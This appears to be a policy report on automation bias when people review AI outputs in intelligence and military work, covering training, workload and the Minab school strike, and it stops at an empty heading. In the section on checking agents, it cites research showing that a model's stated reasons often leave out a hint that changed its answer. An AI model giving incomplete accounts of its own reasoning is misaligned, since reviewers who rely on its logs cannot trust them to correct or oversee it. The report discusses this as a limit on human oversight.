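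People miss a larger share of impostors when impostors are rare. In an older face-matching experiment that Mueller and colleagues describe, people missed about a quarter of the impostors when half of the pairs were impostors, but nearly half of them when only one pair in ten was. Most of the other face-matching studies used equal numbers of matching and impostor pairs, so they probably overstate how well people would catch impostors at work.

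Whether people should trust a tool more or less depends on how accurate the tool is. In *Examining human reliance on artificial intelligence in decision making* (2026), a study with Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, Pearson, Dror and colleagues asked 295 people whether faces were real or computer-generated and gave them advice that was right only half the time. Among those who thought the advice came from AI, people with a favourable view of AI were worse at telling the faces apart. But Hua and colleagues describe earlier face-matching work with an accurate system, in which people who trusted the automation more got better results.

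However, Pearson and colleagues' participants agreed with right advice much more often than with wrong advice, by about 13 faces out of 40, so they were not simply obeying it.

### Wrongful arrests

Police cases show the harm such mistakes can do outside a laboratory. Some intelligence personnel use the same kind of search as the police did in these cases.

Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams after running a poor surveillance image of a thief through a face search. The search produced Williams, and a security contractor who had seen only the footage then picked him out of a set of photographs. The city's police chief blamed the arrest on sloppy investigators. In 2023 the same force wrongly arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking after a face match and a victim's identification. The Washington Post had counted at least eight wrongful arrests of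 this kind in the United States by January 2025.

In both Detroit cases somebody appeared to confirm the match. But face-recognition software finds people who look like the person in the picture, so a witness who is asked whether the match looks like the culprit may well say yes because of the same resemblance, and the identification isn't really a second source. Police have sometimes weakened such identifications further by prompting witnesses to agree with suggestive remarks, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes*. The paper attributes the arrests both to the software and to people's failure to follow effective procedures.

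Courts have sometimes encouraged this by treating the match as only a lead. *Witness-Washing* (2025), a law-review article, quotes a ruling that a match's "[r]eliability does not matter" because the match isn't evidence and only puts the investigator on the right track. Intelligence agencies give a similar assurance when they promise not to act solely on a tool's lead, but this protects people only if the work that follows is independent of the lead.

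The London officers who trusted live face recognition too much also tended to act on it, stopping people the system had wrongly picked out. Researchers called this a "presumption to intervene", according to Computer Weekly.

These cases can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many other wrongful arrests there have been or how many false matches officers have thrown out. Police in Massachusetts alone have run at least hundreds of face searches a year since 2006, yet public defenders there had not been told of the technology's use in any of their clients' cases, according to the campaign site Privacy SOS.

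### Radiologists and civil servants

Much of this evidence comes from people without special skill, so it may not apply to an agency's expert analysts. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested experts, asking 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and put each into one of the standard categories for how suspicious it looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for every image, and 12 of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

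When the AI's suggestion was right, radiologists at all levels of experience chose the right category about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right only about 20% of the time, and moderately experienced ones about 25%. Experience helped a good deal, but even very experienced radiologists were right only about 45% of the time.

No group read the images without a suggestion, so some of the drop may have had other causes, such as harder images. But the drop is so large that other causes probably don't explain most of it. Radiologists have years of training and, unlike most analysts, usually find out eventually whether they were right.

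*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2023) reports a more reassuring result for a different sort of decision. In three experiments in the Netherlands, two with members of the public and one with 1,345 civil servants, participants made decisions about teachers' contracts. They were given a prediction that conflicted with other information, and were no more likely to follow it when it came from an algorithm than when it came from a human expert.

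This compared two advisers, so it doesn't show that people resisted bad advice. Howard and colleagues also found no difference between the two advisers, and their volunteers were clearly swayed by both. A warning only about AI might therefore miss part of the problem, since an analyst may be just as ready to accept a wrong identification from a respected colleague.

Alon-Barkat and Busuioc also tested for what they call selective adherence, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. They found it in the second experiment with the public, but not among the civil servants. The civil servants took part soon after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority, relying partly on an algorithm, had wrongly accused thousands of parents of benefit fraud. The researchers think the scandal had made officials more alert to discrimination. They may be right, but the experiment can't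 prove it, and it is unclear how long such an effect would last.

If the student in Ohio has a foreign name and family abroad, selective adherence would make the analyst quicker to accept a flag on this student and quicker to dismiss one on somebody else. An agency that looked only at its average override rate would see nothing unusual.

### Do people and AI together beat the better of the two?

Vaccaro and colleagues combined results from 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better.

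Adding AI tended to improve results when people were better than the AI at the task, but adding a person tended to make results worse when the AI was better. Combinations of people and AI also did worse at choosing between options, as in most flagging and matching, than at creating something, such as text.

This fits the face-matching results, in which people improved with help but still performed much worse than the system. It also supports the view that review can do harm when the tool outperforms the staff who check it.

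The experiments in the meta-analysis were published between 2020 and mid-2023, and AI has improved greatly since then. AI now does better than people alone on more tasks, so an ordinary human check probably lowers accuracy on more tasks too. But many of these studies used set tasks and gave people the same information as the AI, so they are weaker evidence about an analyst who can learn more by ringing a colleague.

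### Language models and repeated use

A language model can give an analyst a wrong answer with a plausible argument for it. One of the few randomised trials of how this affects professionals comes from medicine. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025), Qazi and colleagues asked 44 doctors in Pakistan to diagnose six written cases and let them consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

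Doctors who received only sound recommendations scored 84.9% on average, and those who received flawed recommendations in three of the six cases scored 73.3%. All of them had taken a course on AI, and nobody had told them to use the advice. The scores cover all six cases, so the drop on the three with flawed advice was presumably larger. The trial was small, and the model is now old. A better model would make fewer such mistakes, but the remaining ones might be harder to notice.

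Most experiments last less than an hour, but an analyst may use the same tool for years. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) reviewed 274 randomised trials of people with algorithmic help. Only 51 of the trials addressed the possibility that people's behaviour changes as they get used to that help.

Wang and Baiocchi propose measuring a tool's effects separately. In an invented example, analysts are right 70% of the time without a tool and 80% on their first day with it, an immediate gain of 10 points. After six months of continued use, they are right 74% of the time. Habit has lowered their accuracy by 6 points, leaving an overall benefit of 4. If the agency then takes the tool away and their accuracy falls to 65%, they are 5 points worse than if they had never had it. A trial that ended after the first day would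 measure only the 10-point gain.

Habit could also have the opposite effect. Wang and Baiocchi consider people who come to trust a tool too much, people who start ignoring its alerts, and people who gradually learn when to rely on it. They cite studies which found that a tool's early mistakes can make people sceptical of it later. Habits can also form quickly. The Londoners in Mueller and colleagues' experiment shifted towards "match" within the first 40 pairs.

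The method assumes that the tool stays the same, which is unlikely in the US Department of War, given its push to adopt each new model quickly.

### What carries over to intelligence work

The exact percentages don't apply to intelligence analysts, so it would be wrong to tell Congress that analysts accept 8% of wrong outputs, as cadets did, or 75%, as some Americans did with photographs that vanished after a few seconds. The people in these experiments mostly had to decide from what was on the screen, whereas an analyst can often check another source, such as travel records showing that the student was in Ohio at the time of a supposed meeting abroad.

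The influence of an earlier verdict very probably carries over to intelligence work, since it appeared whether the verdict came from software or a person, and among radiologists as well as volunteers. It makes a chain of reviewers less reliable than it looks. Suppose an analyst and a supervisor each catch three quarters of wrong flags. If they judge independently, only one wrong flag in sixteen gets past both. If the supervisor reads the analyst's conclusion first and always goes along with it, one in four gets past both, the same as with the analyst alone. Most supervisors will fall somewhere between these two cases.

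Years in the job probably won't be enough to make analysts good at judging AI output. They weren't enough for passport staff. Experience did help the radiologists, who are more likely to find out when they were wrong.

The effect of rarity probably carries over too, but it will differ from one tool to another. People tend to miss what they seldom see. If a translation tool is nearly always right, mistranslations are rare, and a linguist will tend to let them through. In the invented screening of 10 million people, about 99 flags in every 100 were false, so real attackers are rare among the people flagged. An analyst who has rightly rejected 98 flags in a row will be inclined to reject the next one. The word "flag" also inclines the analyst to accept it, and no public experiment has measured which influence is stronger in a queue like that.

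The largest gap in this evidence is about errors of omission. The cadets, the passport staff and the people matching faces all judged something they were shown. None of them had to notice a tip that the software had put at the bottom of the queue, or a message that a summary had left out.

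## What training changes and what it should contain

A series of experiments in Berlin tested whether people check an automated aid more carefully after they have seen it fail, and one measured errors of omission. Participants ran a simulated life-support system for a spacecraft. When something broke, the aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and recommended a repair. Participants could check the aid by clicking on tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings, but they also had two smaller tasks to do.

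### Practice on failures

The first experiment in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) had 24 participants. Some trainees saw the diagnostic aid make wrong diagnoses during practice, while others were only told that it could be wrong. Those who had seen it fail later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly. But the practice didn't eliminate careless checking, and it didn't make people watch the system more closely while the aid was silent.

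Bahner and colleagues then tested the opposite kind of failure on 23 engineering students. They told all the students that the aid could fail and should be cross-checked. For about half of them, the aid also stayed silent during two of the ten faults in practice. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly before it missed one. It later missed another and misdiagnosed the last fault.

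| | Warned only | Warned, and practised on missed alarms |
|---|---:|---:|
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

The practice helped students a great deal with the kind of failure they had practised on, but did not help with the other kind. An analyst who has practised dismissing messages the tool wrongly flagged may therefore be no better at noticing one it should have flagged. Each group had only about a dozen people, so the exact percentages mean little, but the gap at the first missed alarm is too large to be due to chance.

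The students who had only heard a warning did nearly as well as the others once the aid had actually failed. They presumably noticed the failure because the cabin's readings went far out of range. An analyst gets no such signal when a tool ranks an important message last, so an agency that wants its analysts to learn from failures has to stage some.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, in *Misuse of automation* (2010), ran a larger version with 88 students. They too warned everybody to cross-check. Half of the students saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis early in the session. When it gave a wrong diagnosis at the end, two of these 44 students followed it, compared with nine of the 44 who had never seen it fail. Students who worked through 20 correct diagnoses between the two errors slowly regained trust in the aid but kept checking almost everything. The session lasted about two hours, so it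 can't show whether the effect would last a month in an office.

Eleven students followed the wrong diagnosis. Six hadn't opened all the readings they needed. The other five had, but four of them couldn't correctly recall what they had just looked at. Three of those four said the nitrogen flow was normal when it was much too low. The fifth student knew that the readings contradicted the aid but followed it anyway, and couldn't clearly explain why. More documents or a stricter rule about opening them would not have helped these five.

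Even without an earlier failure, Reichenbach and colleagues' students followed the wrong diagnosis only about 20% of the time, compared with 74% for Bahner and colleagues' students. One possible reason is that Reichenbach and colleagues admitted only people who had passed a test of diagnosing faults without the aid. The experiments differed in other ways too, so this is a guess, but it is a reason to test whether analysts can do the job themselves before asking them to check a machine's work.

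### Knowing about the bias and catching errors

Telling people about automation bias is much cheaper than staging failures for them, but reviews of the research disagree about whether it works. According to *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, a 2010 review, automation bias affects experts as well as novices and "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (2017) reports "little success" for several remedies, including lessons about the bias, prompts to verify and even exposure to failures. But *Check the box!*, a 2023 study of hiring software, describes a flight-simulator experiment in which people who learned about the bias and were encouraged to verify did better than people who got neither.

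Part of the disagreement is about what "prevent" means. The Berlin practice didn't prevent every error, since two of the 44 students who had seen the aid fail still followed its wrong advice. But an agency would be glad to cut a 20% error rate to under 5%. The flight-simulator result is harder to interpret because the participants received both an explanation and an instruction to verify, and the instruction alone may have produced the effect.

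Newer tests of general lessons about AI are discouraging. In *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, Puppart and Aru (2025) gave a randomly chosen group of final-year school students a text on how ChatGPT works, where it fails and how to use it. The students then solved maths puzzles with recommendations, half of which were wrong. They adopted about 52% of the wrong recommendations. The text didn't significantly reduce this, but it did make students ignore more of the right ones, so they became more suspicious without getting better at telling which recommendations were wrong.

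Results from a short text for teenagers are weak evidence about a professional course. However, the Pakistani doctors in Qazi and colleagues' trial had all taken a course on AI, and flawed recommendations still lowered their scores. The trial had no comparison group of untrained doctors, so the course may have helped somewhat. The West Point comparison is also inconclusive.

Introducing a tool only through its successes may even do harm. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that the researchers in the mammography experiment made the supposed AI right about each of the first ten images to establish its credibility. A vendor's demonstration probably has much the same effect. The Berlin results suggest showing new users a failure in the first hour.

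Researchers have tested some of the face-matching courses that agencies buy. Towler, Kemp and colleagues (2019), in *Do professional facial image comparison training courses work?*, reviewed eleven courses for police, national security and other government staff, then tested four of them on 152 novices and 236 practitioners. The one-hour and half-day courses didn't improve accuracy, although 93% of trainees believed they had improved. A three-day course that taught people to compare faces feature by feature produced small gains on some tests and none on others.

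Forensic facial examiners, by contrast, usually train under a mentor for months or longer, and they outperform ordinary reviewers. That may be because long training works, or because people who are already good at comparing faces become examiners and stay. Only a trial that randomly assigned people to long training could separate these explanations, and it would take years.

To judge a course, an agency has to give trainees both correct and incorrect AI outputs, then count how many incorrect ones they catch and how many correct ones they reject. It can't judge the course by whether trainees liked it, finished it or can define automation bias.

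### A course for each role

Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to three sources: the user, the technical design and the organisation. Training operators directly addresses only the first. The people who choose the tool and set the workload control much of the other two, so they also need training, of a different kind. The table lists what the course should cover, who needs each part, and how strong the reasons for including it are.

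| What to teach | Who needs it | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| The tool's error rates on the data actually used | Everyone, but approving officials in most detail | Mostly judgement |
| Base rates | Everyone | Arithmetic; experiments on how to teach it |
| Practice on known wrong outputs | Operators and supervisors | Experiments outside intelligence |
| Judging before seeing the output | Operators and supervisors | Mixed evidence |
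| Legal limits on searches | Operators, supervisors and approving officials | Law |
| When to stop and escalate | Operators and supervisors | Judgement |
| How to report misuse | Everyone | Judgement |
| Doing the work unaided | Operators and supervisors | Indirect evidence |

**Operators** need the longest course. It should begin with how often the tool is wrong on the material in their own queue. If a translation model is 80% accurate overall but much worse on one dialect, a linguist who works on that dialect needs the lower figure. Knowing the error rate won't by itself make someone a good reviewer. Hua and colleagues told participants exactly how accurate the face-matching system was, but the participants still accepted most of its mistakes.

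Base rates are easier to teach than many people assume, as long as the teacher uses counts of people instead of percentages. Sedlmeier and Gigerenzer (2001), in *Teaching Bayesian reasoning in less than two hours*, found that people who learned to turn base-rate problems into counts kept the skill better than people who learned Bayes' formula. An operator should be able to work out, from the tool's figures and a rough idea of how rare the targets are, that only about one flag in 100 is right. A separate test would be needed to show that operators who can do this calculation also reject more false flags.

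Practice on known wrong outputs has the best evidence behind it, and the Berlin results show that it has to cover every kind of error the tool can make, including false flags, missed messages and mistranslations. This is harder for an agency that changes models often, as the Department of War plans to, because practice on an earlier model's failures could prepare analysts for errors that no longer happen.

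The habit of writing down a judgement before seeing the tool's output is worth teaching, because it makes the operator read the original and leaves a record of what they thought at the time. But it isn't a sufficient safeguard by itself. Participants in Hua and colleagues' study wrote down their judgements first, and then often changed their right answers to match the system's wrong ones.

The legal part of the course has to cover more than forbidden searches. Under the Section 702 rules, with few exceptions, an analyst may search the collected messages for an American's name only if the search is reasonably likely to return foreign intelligence. But a language model can return information about the same American in answer to a question that names nobody. Operators need to practise recognising when this has happened and to know what to do with the result.

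Operators also need a simple rule for when to stop. For example, they might have to pass a case on whenever the original message is missing, two translations disagree, or the only support for a flag comes from the tool that raised it. The exact rule is a matter of judgement, and an agency should revise it as it learns where cases go wrong. Training should also prepare operators to report misuse by giving them the name of an office outside their own chain of command and having them file a practice report with it.

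**Supervisors** should do the operators' exercises and one more, in which they decide a sample of cases before reading the analyst's conclusion, since a supervisor who reads it first will tend to agree with it. They should also practise being contradicted, for example by rehearsing what to ask when a junior analyst objects at a bad moment, as an officer did on the *Vincennes*. No experiment on AI shows that such a rehearsal helps, but it would take little time or money.

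**Officials who approve a tool** need to be able to read a test report and notice what is missing from it, but they don't need to be good at reading flags. The report might not say whether the vendor tested the tool on the agency's own messages or on tidy English text, how many flags a day it will produce, or how many people will read them. Officials shouldn't be allowed to approve the invented screening if they can't work out that it needs about three dozen reviewers. The White House's Memorandum 11 ordered intelligence and defence officials to submit standard methods for testing national security AI by 3 October 2026. Those methods could supply some of the missing information if they include tests on each agency's data.

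**Readers of finished reports**, such as policymakers and commanders, may have only half an hour. They should learn to ask whether software found the person, whether anybody read the original material, and whether the second source would exist if the software had not flagged the person first. This works only if reports identify what the software contributed, and those sent to senior Israeli commanders reportedly did not.

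### One exercise from start to finish

Suppose an agency wants to certify analysts for the queue that contained the student in Ohio. It collects 100 entries whose answers it already knows. Some come from old cases that later evidence settled. Linguists have to write others, because the agency often never finds out whether a real flag was right.

The analysts spend the first day on a separate practice set and see the answer after each entry. The set includes messages the tool flagged wrongly, messages it missed, and bad translations. On the second day they take the test and get no answers until the end. They have as much time per entry as the real job allows. At five minutes each, the 100 entries take a little over eight hours.

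In one entry, the tool has scored a message 94 and summarized it as "device will reach the hall on Friday, 200 people expected". The trainee first sees only the original message and the ones before it. A cousin has written to the student about a delivery to a hall, and two messages earlier somebody mentions the bride. The trainee writes "harmless, probably a wedding" and only then opens the tool's entry.

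The score and the word "device" are alarming, so the trainee checks the original and finds that the word means "generator". If the student is a citizen or holds a green card, the exercise also tests whether the trainee knows the legal limits on searches. The trainee shouldn't search all the collected messages for the student's name, even as a precaution, because nothing in the file makes such a search likely to return foreign intelligence. The trainee rejects the flag, records the reason, and reports the mistranslation to the team that maintains the tool.

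In some other entries, the threat is real but the summary is dull. In a few, the original is missing, and the only right answer is to escalate to a supervisor. Escalating a clear case counts as a mistake, because otherwise a nervous trainee could pass by escalating everything.

| Entries | Number | To pass |
|---|---:|---|
| False flags | 50 | Reject at least 45 |
| Real flags | 20 | Keep at least 18 |
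| Flags that the file can't settle | 5 | Escalate at least 4 |
| Important messages that the tool didn't flag | 5 | Find at least 4 |
| Harmless messages that the tool didn't flag | 20 | Pick out no more than 2 |

An analyst who makes a single unlawful search also fails. The other pass marks are matters of judgement, but their effects can be calculated. An analyst who would reject 95% of false flags in the long run has a 96% chance of getting at least 45 of the 50 right, while one who would reject only 80% has about a 5% chance. The five missed messages are a much cruder test, because an analyst who would find only 60% of such messages would still find four or more about a third of the time.

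Good analysts can also fail by chance. An analyst who is right 95% of the time on every kind of entry would fail at least one line of the table about one time in five, so the agency should allow a second attempt with new entries.

An analyst who passes may still not be good enough for some uses of the tool. In the exercise, 20 of the 75 flags are real, while in the invented screening about one in 100 is. People tend to miss what they rarely see, so analysts will probably miss a larger share of real targets at work than in the test. An analyst who lets through one false flag in ten, the highest rate that passes, would confirm the flags on about 1,000 innocent people in that screening. An agency that finds this unacceptable needs a second independent check or a better tool.

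If most of a class fails, the cause may be too little time rather than the trainees' ability. The agency could test this by repeating the exercise with three times as long for each entry. If the same people then pass, the job can't be done properly in the time currently allowed, and more lessons won't change that.

### What agencies provide

The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which analyses satellite images and maps, has said more in public about its training than most intelligence agencies. Its course, GEOINT Responsible AI Training (GREAT), has one version for people who build AI and one for people who use it, according to DefenseScoop's *NGA launches new training to help personnel adopt AI responsibly*. Anna Rubinstein, the agency's first chief of responsible AI, led the work on the course. NGA's page *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* describes GREAT as a certification programme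 that teaches people to assess risk and responsibility, and says that it will incorporate the law of armed conflict and ways to limit harm to civilians.

Separate versions of the training for builders and users are a good idea because the two groups make different mistakes. A certificate in assessing risk and responsibility would be more useful if it also required users to catch wrong outputs, such as a school that the software had labelled as a barracks.

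NGA has since extended its requirements to everybody. In June 2026, Rear Admiral Michael Baker, its associate director for operations, said that new hires must show they can work with AI and manage data, and that existing staff must take training in both. Edwards (2026), in *Rear Adm. Michael Baker*, reports that Baker already uses AI agents in his own work. A new analyst could easily meet the requirement to work with AI without being able to check its output.

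It isn't clear whether the AI for National Security Curriculum, due by 3 October 2026, exists yet. No public announcement of it had attracted attention by early December, though the agencies could already be using it on classified networks. Under the memorandum, the curriculum's writers had to coordinate it with existing federal courses on AI and cybersecurity, so it may partly be a collection of those courses.

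Two months after that deadline, the Pentagon was still creating some "very basic" but required AI training, according to Rebecca Morgan, who directs the academy of the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (Graham, 2026, *Pentagon is developing baseline AI training for personnel*). This training may or may not be part of the same curriculum. The department had also made AI a "fundamental requirement" in training its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a ‘fundamental requirement’ for cybersecurity staff training*).

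Use of AI has grown much faster. Harper (2026) reported in *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million ‘power users’* that GenAI.mil, the portal through which Pentagon staff reach commercial AI models, had about half a million "power users" by September. Many of them may have taken some other course. But a very basic lesson is unlikely to change their habits much once those habits have formed, and the experiments give little reason to expect a general lesson to help reviewers anyway.

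In 2022 the Pentagon gave one office the job of overseeing responsible use of AI. That office might have pressed for something better, but it is short of staff. By February 2026 it had filled three of its ten authorised posts, according to a GAO finding that Oliverio (2026) describes in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*.

An earlier GAO audit shows that few staff may take training when it is optional. In September 2023 GAO reported that seven federal law-enforcement agencies, including the FBI and CBP, had begun using outside face-recognition services without requiring staff to take any training in face recognition. Agencies with records had run about 60,000 searches without this requirement in place. FBI officials had told colleagues that training was required for one of the services, but in practice the bureau only recommended it. About 5%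 of the roughly 200 staff with access had taken the three-day course.

DHS and the Department of Justice accepted GAO's recommendations, but outsiders can't easily tell how much has changed in practice. CBP has since agreed to buy Clearview AI licences for its targeting staff. Federal guidance requires operator training for high-impact uses of AI. The FBI had left some required steps unfinished in its January 2026 inventory, and operator training may or may not be one of them.

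Full attendance wouldn't have solved the problem either. If the FBI's course resembled the three-day course that Towler and colleagues tested, it would have made its graduates only slightly better at comparing faces. It might still have taught them when they could search and what they could do with a match. That is a good reason to require the course, but an agency shouldn't treat completing it as evidence that the matches are right.

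### Staying able to check

People can also lose skills they were trained in because the tool now does the work that gave them practice. In *Ironies of Automation*, which discusses chemical plants and flight decks, Bainbridge (1983) pointed out that the more advanced a control system is, the more crucial the operator's contribution may become. The operator has to step in when something unusual happens, but gets less and less practice at the ordinary work.

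Experiments have found signs of this within hours. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, compared aids that did different amounts of the work. People who had used the most automated aid had some trouble when they had to do the task by hand again.

The best recent evidence comes from medicine. Four clinics in Poland began using AI in late 2021 to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń et al., 2025) compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after, 1,443 in total. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. Each doctor had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

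This is close to the measurement that Wang and Baiocchi recommend, which is to take the tool away and see how people do. But the researchers didn't assign doctors or patients at random, so something else may have changed at the clinics in those months, such as the workload or the mix of patients. The study also measured how well doctors worked alone, not how well they caught the AI's mistakes. The two are probably related, since a doctor who has become worse at finding growths will presumably also find fewer of those that the AI misses.

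For an analyst, the equivalent skill is reading a thread of messages and noticing what is odd about it. Someone who has read only summaries for a year may lose some of that skill, and someone who joined the agency last year may never have had it. NGA reasonably wants to hire people who are good with AI, but those recruits will need to read a good deal without AI before they can tell when it is wrong.

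Agencies could set aside part of each month for analysts to work on ordinary cases without AI, and test them on this work once or twice a year. No study has tested such a schedule on analysts, so nobody knows how much practice would be enough. It would also take up some of the time that the tools were supposed to save. Where a tool is far better than any person and a mistake does little harm, an agency might reasonably let the skill lapse, but it would then have to stop describing the people who watch the tool as a check on it.

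## How time, workload and screen design affect the check

Even an analyst who can still read raw messages well needs time and outside information to check an AI output. The amount of each varies by output, so a promise of "human review" can mean two minutes of work or two weeks.

### What different outputs cost to check

A face match takes less effort to check than many other outputs because both photographs are on the screen and the reviewer can compare ears, scars and hairlines. People are often bad at this, as the passport studies found, and doing it well can be slow. In *Face recognition accuracy of forensic examiners, superrecognizers, and face recognition algorithms*, Phillips and colleagues (2018) gave professional examiners up to three months to judge 20 pairs of faces with their usual tools.

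A risk score is harder to check. If a system gives a traveller a score of 87, the inputs may be classified, belong to the vendor, or number in the hundreds. The reviewer can't redo the calculation and has to investigate the traveller more or less from scratch, using visa records, old reports and perhaps a call to another agency. Even then, the reviewer may not be able to tell whether 87 was right, because the score is partly a prediction.

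A reviewer can trace each sentence of a summary back to its source, but this does not show what the summary left out. If a model condenses 3,000 documents into two pages, tracing every sentence might take an afternoon. Finding omissions would mean reading all 3,000 documents, which would take 100 hours at two minutes each.

Reading a random sample of 100 documents would take a little over three hours. If the summary left out something that appears in 1% of the documents, the reviewer would have about a 64% chance of finding it. If only one document matters, the chance is about 3%. Sampling is therefore a reasonable way to find out that a summary has missed a theme, but it would probably miss a single message such as the one about Friday.

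Agents add to the work of checking because their errors accumulate. An agent that takes 40 steps and gets each one right 99% of the time will make at least one mistake in about a third of its runs. The reviewer's log lists the searches the agent ran but not the ones it should have run. To judge the seventh step, the reviewer also has to know what the agent had found by the sixth.

Many logs include the model's stated reasons, which help only if they are complete. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), at Anthropic, gave models hints about the answers to test questions. When a hint changed the answer of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, now an old model, its stated reasons mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time.

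Gaube and colleagues therefore treat successful error detection as depending partly on how detectable the errors are, as well as on the person looking for them. There is some evidence that people also rely on a machine more when its output is harder to check. *Automation bias and verification complexity* (Lyell and Coiera, 2017) reviewed 40 studies. Lyell and Coiera found automation bias in people doing a single task, typically a diagnosis that was complicated to verify, although human-factors researchers had mostly thought it arose only when people were juggling several tasks. But few of the studies tested statistically whether people with the automation did worse than people without it, so this is a pattern across very different experiments and not a measured effect.

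In five studies reported in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2023), 731 people solved mazes with help from a simulated AI. They relied on its wrong answers less when an explanation made a hard maze easier to check, or when a right answer earned them more money. On this account, people over-rely on AI partly because they judge that checking isn't worth the effort, so an agency can reduce over-reliance by making output easier to check or by rewarding accuracy more.

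### What ten reviewers can do in a day

In a hypothetical office that receives 1,000 flags a day, ten reviewers working eight-hour shifts without a break have 4,800 minutes in total, or 4.8 minutes per flag. If a proper check takes 30 minutes, they can properly check 160 flags a day and not the other 840. Properly checking all 1,000 would take 62.5 reviewers.

If the agency told reviewers to hurry, they would probably still reject some of the tool's flags but follow its decisions more often. In Hua and colleagues' face-matching study, people relied on the system more when they had less time to look at the faces.

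The agency could also take a quick first look at every flag. Two minutes on each would use 2,000 minutes and leave enough time for 93 proper checks, so the agency would have to discard more than 900 flags at the first look. If ten of the 1,000 were real and it wrongly discarded one in five of those, it would miss two real targets a day. That may well be better than rushing all 1,000, but someone senior should decide.

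The agency could also raise the score that triggers a flag until only 160 flags arrive. This would lose some real targets too, but an official would set the trade-off in advance and could explain it later, whereas a tired reviewer makes the same trade-off without anyone noticing.

### The pace of the 2026 Iran campaign

The American campaign against Iran that began on 28 February 2026 far exceeded the targeting pace that the Army teaches, according to figures from Cameron Stanley, the US Department of War's chief digital and AI officer. He told a conference that, by the Army's teaching, one fire support coordination cell, the staff who coordinate strikes, can handle 13 to 14 targets a day. AFCEA's *DOW, DIA Stress and Invest in AI Needs for the Future* (2026) quotes him as saying that the figure in the campaign was "more than 1,000 a day, I mean 13,000 in 38 days".

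Those numbers don't match, because 13,000 in 38 days averages about 340 a day. The higher figure may describe the start of the campaign. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) reports more than 1,000 targets struck in the first 24 hours, but it comes from a partisan newsletter and its headline goes well beyond its evidence.

The comparison with doctrine is also weaker than it sounds, because it sets one cell beside a whole campaign. About 25 cells working at the taught pace could have handled 340 targets a day, although 1,000 targets would have needed more than 70 cells. Stanley's reported remarks don't include how many people checked the targets or how long they spent on each, so nobody can calculate a review time from them.

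Much of the work went through Palantir's Maven Smart System. According to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, the system combined radar, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield, and generated options for attacking a target. Policy still required people to select every target. Defense One (2026) reported that Admiral Charles Cooper of US Central Command, which ran the campaign, said AI helped planners do hours or days of work in seconds.

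### The school in Minab

On the first day of the war, a strike hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported that it killed 157 people, including 123 children, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Other counts are higher.

No official investigation has publicly established what the people who reviewed this target did. The UN mission concluded that the school building was "the intended point of impact", which rules out a stray missile, and found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed a war crime. But its published conclusions don't cover who examined the target, what they saw or how long they took. American officials had not answered the mission's requests for information and meetings, according to The Korea Times' *UN-backed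 experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026).

The Pentagon's own inquiry might answer those questions, since investigators interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. In a letter to the defense secretary on 8 October, the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) complained that the findings were still secret. They remained secret later that month and do not seem to have been released since.

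Most of what the public knows about the inquiry comes from unnamed people. Early on, some of them told The New York Times (2026) that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The building had once belonged to the military base next door but had been fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, an analyst recorded the change in 2019, but the note went unseen because it was in a system that wasn't connected to the main targeting database.

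Later accounts, which Bloomberg gathered and EconoTimes summarises, add that Maven recommended the site as a target, that some staff trusted its recommendations too much, and that work on target lists had shrunk from hours to minutes. Civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. Crow's letter cites reports that Central Command's team of these specialists had fallen from more than ten people to one. However, sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people, not the software. Retired general David Petraeus believes a person made the final decision, but this is his opinion, not a finding.

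Defense One took the strike as a sign that Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. That may be right, but if the leaks are accurate, more time alone would not have saved the school. A reviewer who spent an hour on the same outdated record would still have seen a military site. The reviewer needed to check a source outside the targeting database, which would probably have been quick, since Semafor notes that a scan of Iranian business listings turned up the school.

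### Slowing the reviewer down

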